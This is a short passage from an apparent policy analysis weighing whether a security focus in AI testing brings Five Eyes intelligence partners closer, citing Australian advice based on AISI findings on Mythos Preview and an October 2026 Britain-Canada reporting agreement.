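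The third claim is that a security focus brings intelligence partners closer together. Australia's signals intelligence agency used AISI's findings on Mythos Preview in its public advice, and Britain and Canada agreed in October 2026 to use Five Eyes channels for sensitive reports. But the Australian advice relied on a published test, and the agreement between Britain and Canada sets out plans. Neither shows that one intelligence agency has given another a secret test result, or that two have tested a model together. Such exchanges would probably be classified, so the lack of public detail is weak evidence of how often they happen.
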